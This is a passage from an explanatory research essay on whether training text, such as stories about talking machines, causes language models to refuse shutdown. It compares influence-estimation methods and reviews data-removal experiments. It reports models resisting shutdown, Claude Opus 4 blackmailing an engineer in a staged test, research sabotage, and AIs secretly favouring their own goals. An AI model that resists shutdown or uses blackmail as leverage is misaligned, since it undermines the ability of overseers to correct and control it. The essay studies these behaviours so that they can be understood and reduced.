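The last row of the table gives results for the Wikipedia model, and the other rows give results for the model with 5.6 billion training tokens. The last column shows the share of the top ten that had the property, for the best influence method.

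| Property | Right and wrong example | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, text removed | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Negative polarity words | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | about half |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | about half |
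| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, main corpus | "Warsaw" or another city as Poland's capital | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the grammar pairs, so removing the text destroyed the ability in three of the four cases. Quantifiers were the exception, possibly because the filter missed some examples.

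The facts are a less clean test. Of the 3,221 Wikipedia facts, the model trained without the supporting sentences lost 261 that the full model knew. The net loss was only about 100, so it must also have gained roughly 160 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger's team attribute some gains to the removal of wrong answers. For example, a model can become more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital when Warsaw is gone from the corpus. But with so many unexpected gains, some of the 261 losses probably also had causes unrelated to the removed sentences. No method could trace those losses to the missing text, so they make the influence scores look worse than they are.

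### How the estimators compared

The researchers compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with BM25, the word search. K-FAC was the best influence method for all four points of grammar, TrackStar was the best for facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. Across all the training text, sentences with the property had higher average influence than the rest for most combinations of property, method and corpus size.

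The word search, BM25, found reflexive pronouns perfectly. The two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so searching for the difference finds sentences with the right one. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else. It did worse on facts largely because it searched only for the words that differed between the two test sentences. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France" to search for, and BM25 did much better when it could use the whole correct sentence.

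All the shares in the table come from contrasting the right sentence with the wrong one, like the earlier contrast between refusing and consenting. Sindlinger's team also ranked text by its influence on the correct sentence alone, as an analyst without a ready-made wrong answer would have to do. The results changed little for quantifiers, word order or facts, but for polarity words and reflexives, the correct sentence alone wasn't enough to find the relevant text.

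Grosse and colleagues traced only the refusal, so their list corresponds to the ranking without a contrast. We don't know whether a refusal to be shut down behaves more like the quantifiers or the reflexives.

### What the off-target passages were

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the target grammar contained part of it. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive, but it could still teach a model something about "the boy hurt himself", because "his" and "himself" both agree with "the boy". For polarity words, the top-ranked sentences included some with a negation but no polarity word, and some with the reverse.

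Some of the sentences with the right grammar used different words from the test sentence. About 30 percent of the polarity sentences had a different polarity word, such as "ever" instead of "anymore". For reflexives and word order, fewer than 3 percent differed in this way on average.

The lists for facts were stranger. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences in the top-ten lists mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 percent, which overlaps with the other two groups. The researchers blame their practice of scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence. Some sentences shared only the relation, like "capital of", and named another country or none.

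Such passages are not necessarily noise. In their grammar study, Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that did not contain the construction being tested, and the models did worse on it. For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of these sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction. Direct examples made up a median of 5.7 percent of the most influential text. The rest shared parts of the construction's structure much more often than random sentences did.

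Dai's team reduced the noise from retraining by giving each new model the same starting weights and data order as the model they compared it with. They warn that their experiment validates groups of sentences and does not show that a score predicts the size of an effect.

The passage about the man dying of thirst, which came second on the shutdown list, could therefore be a real cause of the refusal, just as the example about the boy's knee may help a model with "himself". The refusal partly expresses a wish to survive, and a text can teach that part without featuring a machine. But the same reasoning could be used to defend any passage on the list, including the one about the car dealer and the worthless voucher. Dai and Sindlinger could say which sentences shared part of the grammar because linguists have described that grammar in detail. No comparable theory describes what makes up a refusal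 to be shut down, so readers have to decide for themselves what counts as a partial match.

Even when the researchers knew that a certain kind of text had taught the model an ability, that text often filled half or less of the top ten. A method that works moderately well might therefore return six passages without a talking machine. But passages can also rank high without being relevant. In the test on facts, most of the top sentences shared a name with the question without stating the fact. Similarly, a passage can rank high because it features a talking computer, even if it contains nothing about refusing to be switched off. HAL's countdown scene fits this description fairly well.

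### The test that is missing for shutdown

No published study appears to have run this procedure on a question about shutdown. A researcher would train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the AI-themed text, then check whether the first model favours refusal over consent by a wider margin than the second. If it does, the researcher would compute influence scores for the refusal and check whether the top-ranked passages are among those removed from the second model's training data. Repeating all of Sindlinger's experiments would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor, so the test is feasible at that scale.

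One of the two difficulties is that Sindlinger's models were all smaller than the smallest model in the 2023 study, whose top passages matched the refusal mainly in wording. Related rather than exact matches may become more common as models grow. A test on models of Sindlinger's size would show whether the method can find the cause of a refusal in a small model, but not whether the list of passages for the large model is right.

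The procedure also works only for properties that a filter can pick out and that particular examples carry. A filter can find most texts about AI, but a model may learn from many other sources how someone talks when they want to go on living. If the model trained without AI-themed text refused as readily as the other, the influence scores would have no difference to recover. That would still be an important result, because it would mean that the texts about talking machines near the top of the list were not needed to produce the answer.

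Researchers could avoid this by planting the cause themselves. They could write several thousand stories in which an invented kind of machine objects to shutdown for an invented reason, and mix them into the corpus before training. If the trained model gave that reason in its answers, the planted stories should have the highest influence scores. In Rosser and Lee's similar test on fine-tuning data, EK-FAC did better than chance but missed many of the planted documents. A pretraining corpus would be a much harder test because the planted stories would be a tiny fraction of the text.

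### Warning signs in an attribution claim

Some features of a claim about where a model's answer came from should make a reader more cautious:

- It says that the model gave the answer because of one passage. Scores estimate the effect of a slight adjustment to a finished model, and for large models they are small.
- It depends on a passage's exact rank. A different random seed or compression scheme might reorder the list.
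- It shows a few striking passages without the rest of the list, or without random passages for comparison.
- It adds up individual scores to say how much a whole class of text mattered.
- The researchers validated the method on a smaller model or a different kind of answer, or on fine-tuning data when the claim is about pretraining.
- They did not compare the list with one from a plain word search.
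- They treat a shared theme as the cause, and nobody has trained a model without the texts that share it.

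## Testing the link by changing the training text

An influence score is a prediction about a finished model. If several high-scoring passages feature talking machines, we can therefore hypothesize that text of this kind made the model more likely to refuse to be shut down. The direct test is to change the training text, retrain the model and see whether its answers change.

### Removing, adding and rewriting

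Researchers can remove a kind of text, add more of it, or change a single feature of it, for instance by giving HAL's lines to a human sailor.

Attribution tries to find out whether the model would have given its answer without the text, and removing the text from the training data comes closest to testing this. If a model that never read about talking machines refuses shutdown less often than an otherwise identical model that did, such text was part of the cause. Adding stories about rebellious computers can show that more of them would make a model refuse more often, but not that the corpus already had enough of them to matter, or that the model didn't learn to refuse from something else.

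If adding text to a model's training produces a behaviour, that is weak evidence that similar text caused the behaviour in the original model, because many kinds of text can change how a model behaves. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built thousands of small fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary data on topics other than shutdown, and some of them made models resist shutdown more often.

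When adding text to the training data has little effect, the result is also hard to interpret. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found directions inside four open-weight models that made the models misaligned when amplified. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these directions most strongly, and found many about villains, domination and coercive control. Fine-tuning on those documents, lightly edited into chat answers, hardly made the models misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. But when a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, fine-tuning on these raised the rate to 10.4 percent with far less incoherence, compared with 4.0 percent when the new text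 was based on randomly chosen documents.

The human-written documents may still have helped form these directions during pretraining. Adding them to a finished chat model is a different test, partly because they look nothing like a chat. Vetter and colleagues write that the direct test, filtering or adding such documents during pretraining, was beyond their budget.

Removing texts about AI requires a complete new training run, because it has to happen before pretraining starts. The results can also be misleading, since other text may teach the same thing and hide the effect, and a filter for stories about machines will also remove some unrelated text.

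### Pretraining without text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the main experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. Each run used about 20,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time.

One model was trained on the unaltered corpus. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the web text and 7.9 percent of the later documents, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating documents they had kept. Other models were trained on the full corpus plus about 1 percent synthetic text, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either the harmful or the acceptable action. The synthetic documents included research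 papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question tells the model that it is an AI, describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is how often the model picks the harmful action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

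The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles. The researchers wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

Every model then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. This stage used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

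| Pretraining text | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Harmful AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful AIs added only at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
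| Text about AI removed, well-behaved AIs added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Only the second row tests whether text already in the corpus had an effect. Before post-training, removing the text about AI lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Post-training reduced the first gap to about 6 points, and the filtered model did better under all four system prompts the researchers tried.

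Bias towards one answer position may have widened these gaps, but it probably accounts for only a few points. Guessing would give 50 percent on questions with two options, so the full-corpus model's 45 percent shows only a slight preference for the acceptable action. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would also score 50 percent, and the full-corpus model had the strongest position bias. To explain the whole 14-point gap, position would have to decide about three quarters of that model's answers, and the model would then pick its favoured position almost 90 percent of the time. According to the researchers, that figure was between 40 and 60 percent for most prompts.

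A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't train a control model with a random 9 percent of the corpus removed. The blocklist must have caught a lot of ordinary technology news, and we can't tell how much losing that mattered. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, so the reported error margins reflect differences between prompts but not the variation that retraining on the same text could cause.

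A separate personality test gave the opposite result. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the full-corpus model on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers suspect that it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to chance.

When the researchers added text about harmful AIs throughout training, it had a surprisingly small effect, raising the rate by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on the unchanged corpus. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen a lot of it. When they added the documents only at the very end of training, the rate rose sharply and stayed above the baseline after post-training. The amount of such text in a corpus is therefore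 not enough to predict how an assistant will behave, because its timing in training also matters.

### How far the questions concern shutdown

The questions cover many safety topics, including deception, flattery, deliberately doing badly on tests, protecting one's goals and seeking power. The researchers wrote the harmful options to be useful for many goals, for example by letting the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. That is the reasoning in the essay about the coffee-fetching robot, so the subject is close to that of the self-preservation responses traced in 2023. But the rates in the table pool all the topics, so the drop for questions about shutdown alone could be much larger or smaller.

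The models also only had to choose between two prepared actions. In the 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues measured the probability of a whole reply in which the assistant says that it enjoys living and learning. Whether a model prefers the more or less honest action may not predict whether it would write a plea like that.

With these reservations, the experiment supports the broader part of the attribution result, that AI-themed text affects how a model expects an AI to behave. It tests a whole class of text at once, where adding up individual influence scores is least reliable. It doesn't show the influence of any particular passage. The blocklist would have left in the passage about the man dying of thirst. It would probably have removed the HAL scene and many of the essays about paperclips, so we can't tell whether the fiction or the essays mattered more.

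The researchers also added 5,219 rewritten works of fiction, about 880 million tokens in total, to a filtered corpus. One was a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction lowered misalignment much less than the documents about specific high-stakes situations did. This may be partly because novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, and partly because the other documents closely resembled the test questions. Dense descriptions of what AIs do may therefore affect a model more, token for token, than stories do. That fits the paperclips list, where the passages came from essays and articles, but the experiment used only friendly AIs and a model too small for us to learn much about current ones.

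### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In Anthropic's blackmail test, a model working as an email agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. The company's researchers considered three explanations. The training meant to make the model well behaved might have rewarded the wrong thing, other parts of its training might have had a bad side effect, or its safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining.

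The researchers settled on the last explanation. At the time, almost all of the model's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but the blackmail happened when it worked as an agent with tools. They also ran a smaller version of their post-training on a smaller model, and its misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off. This is evidence against the first explanation, since faulty rewards should have raised the rate. It is weaker evidence about the second, because the run focused on alignment data and left out most of the other training.

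Anthropic also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was high in both cases. Anthropic concludes that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that it behaves worse when it is less attached to the character that safety training gave it. The result suggests that safety training applied mainly to that character, but it doesn't show what the model falls back on otherwise. That could be science fiction, or it could be how people in novels and news reports behave when threatened. Giving the same emails to a human office manager in the story would help separate these explanations. If the model also made the manager resort to blackmail, stories about machines would be a less likely cause.

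None of this evidence traces the behaviour to particular training texts. The researchers didn't compute influence scores for the blackmail or remove anything from the pretraining corpus. They inferred from the model's response to further training that it most likely learned such behaviour from science fiction.

The table shows how different kinds of added training changed the results. The first three rows are averages across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, all on Claude Sonnet 4.

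| Added training | Misalignment before | Misalignment after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 transcripts of an AI turning down similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | 3% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about admirable AIs (blackmail test only) | 65% | 19% |

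The third row shows why adding training text can't identify a cause. In these conversations, a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, so no AI is threatened. They worked at least as well as anything else, but that doesn't mean the model blackmailed because its training data contained too little advice.

The stories are closer to the proposed cause. In one experiment, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution, then on ordinary chats. None of the stories was written to target blackmail, yet the model did significantly better on the tests than one trained without them. When the researchers supplemented the other documents with about 12,000 stories that narrate a character's thoughts and feelings, misalignment fell further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These results show that fiction about AI can change how a model acts in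 a staged shutdown scenario, which the *Alignment Pretraining* results on fiction left in doubt. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories were necessary.

Anthropic also reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. The company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios, so a good score on the test doesn't show that the underlying expectations changed.

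The models' reasoning in the blackmail test also differed from the 2023 refusal. In one example Anthropic published, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that it could not do so once decommissioned, and decided to use the affair as leverage. This reasoning fits the planning account better than the prototype's remark about enjoying life does, although a model could also have picked up the argument from essays on AI risk.

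Another experiment supports the idea that training documents used before post-training affect what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification for the models' behavior. Models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

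### Letting influence scores choose the data

In those experiments, researchers chose the text by its subject, but testing attribution requires choosing it by influence scores. Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues did this for harmful fine-tuning data in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025). *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for data attribution, reports that filtering by their scores worked as well as or better than filtering with a classifier for harmful content.

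Paulo and colleagues later ran a larger test. Four of its five authors had worked on the earlier study, so it isn't an independent confirmation. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice, used influence scores to choose examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each choice, with different starting weights and data orders. Removing the fifth with the highest scores lowered the misalignment rate, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it. The rate changed little when they removed a random fifth or the fifth that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, rated the worst.

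The researchers also tested the middle of the ranking by dividing the examples into ten equal groups by influence score and training a separate model on each. The model trained on the highest-scoring group had a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a model trained on a random tenth of the examples, and the model trained on the lowest-scoring group was about 20 points below. In between, the rate mostly fell as the scores fell. For fine-tuning data of this kind, influence scores therefore predict the effect of retraining, at least for groups of hundreds of examples.

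EK-FAC's advantage over the WildGuard classifier depended on the data. When half of the examples were good advice, WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly, and removing the examples it chose changed the rate about as much as removing those chosen by EK-FAC. Influence scores were more useful when every example was harmful and the task was to find the ones that mattered most. A search for the causes of a refusal involves both situations, because a classifier can find stories about reluctant computers but would be unlikely to flag a story about a thirsty man.

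They also found that scores worked best on the model that produced them. For advice about cars, the scores of most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for other topics some correlations were negative. The scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. In the 2023 study, the smaller models that Grosse and colleagues used as stand-ins for the assistant were more closely related to it than Llama is to OLMo, but the lists may still differ from the ones the assistant would have produced.

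Paulo and colleagues also could not explain why the influential examples mattered. They had a language model rate each example for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the model less than choosing them by influence did. A reader who attributes the HAL scene's rank to its theme is giving the same kind of explanation without testing it.

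Pretraining text about AI is also very different from a few thousand examples of bad advice, which were all the models read in fine-tuning and which pushed them in one direction. Rosser and Lee got much weaker results with ordinary fine-tuning data, as described earlier. When they removed the markers for bold type from all of the training documents, the retrained model used bold type just as often. When they trained on coding problems alone, most of the behaviours they were trying to remove still appeared.

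Refusing harmful requests was the exception, and the researchers ran an extra check on it. Training on coding problems alone did not make the model refuse more often, but adding the documents that their methods had ranked highest for refusal did. Removing text and then putting it back gives stronger evidence than either step alone, because a model that merely got worse from having less data is unlikely to recover just that one behaviour.

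### The missing experiment

We know of no study that has used influence scores for an answer about shutdown to choose which pretraining text to remove. In the simplest version of such a study, researchers would remove the top-ranked passages from one copy of a corpus and the same number of random passages from another, train a model on each copy, and compare the models' answers about being shut down.

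Part of this is possible without training any new models. *Alignment Pretraining* released its models and filtered corpora. Two of the models, one trained with text about AI and one without, are close to the pair that the controlled evaluation in the previous section requires, so someone could run that evaluation on a set of shutdown questions. If the scores work, the text that the blocklist removed, which is 9 percent of the corpus, should make up a far larger share of the top-scoring text.

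The full experiment requires removing more text than an ordinary scan can find. A corpus of 500 billion tokens contains about a billion passages of 512 tokens, so a scan of 10 million covers 1 percent of them. Removing the top 1 percent of the scanned passages would delete only 100,000, or one in 10,000 of the whole corpus, and would probably have no effect because about a hundred times as many similar passages would remain. Researchers could instead train a fast classifier to tell high-scoring passages from low-scoring ones and run it on the rest of the corpus. By comparison, in the grammar study described earlier, Dai and colleagues removed about 2.5 percent of the training text for each phenomenon.

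Removing a random set of texts is the minimum control, but it can't show whether an effect comes from the removed texts' high influence scores or from their AI theme. A third copy of the corpus should therefore lose an equal amount of AI-themed text with low scores, such as product reviews and business news. If removing either kind of AI-themed text lowered refusals equally, the theme would matter and the ranking would add nothing. If only removing the high-scoring text made a difference, the scores would be useful for distinguishing texts that a keyword filter can't.

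The questions should vary in wording, and some should not invite a refusal the way the prototype's request for consent did. For each question, the researchers could measure how much more probable refusal is than consent, and let the models write their own answers. They should do this before and after identical post-training, because the gap between models shrank during post-training in *Alignment Pretraining*. A few unrelated tests would show whether a model had merely become worse at everything.

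Training a model of 6.9 billion parameters, the size used in *Alignment Pretraining*, twice on each of four versions of the corpus, one of them complete, would take about 160,000 GPU hours. Training twice on each version would give at least a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. Model size is the harder problem. At 6.4 billion parameters, the passages that Grosse and colleagues found for the trade query still looked mostly irrelevant, and the passages about talking machines came from a model eight times as large. A negative result at 6.9 billion parameters would therefore not test the passages found for the larger model.

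If removing the top-ranked text lowered refusals, the researchers could put it back in altered form. One version could replace the machine in each story with a person, and another could keep the machine but have it accept being switched off. If refusals returned with the human version, the model had been learning how anyone under threat speaks, and filtering out stories about AI would not have been enough to prevent the refusals.
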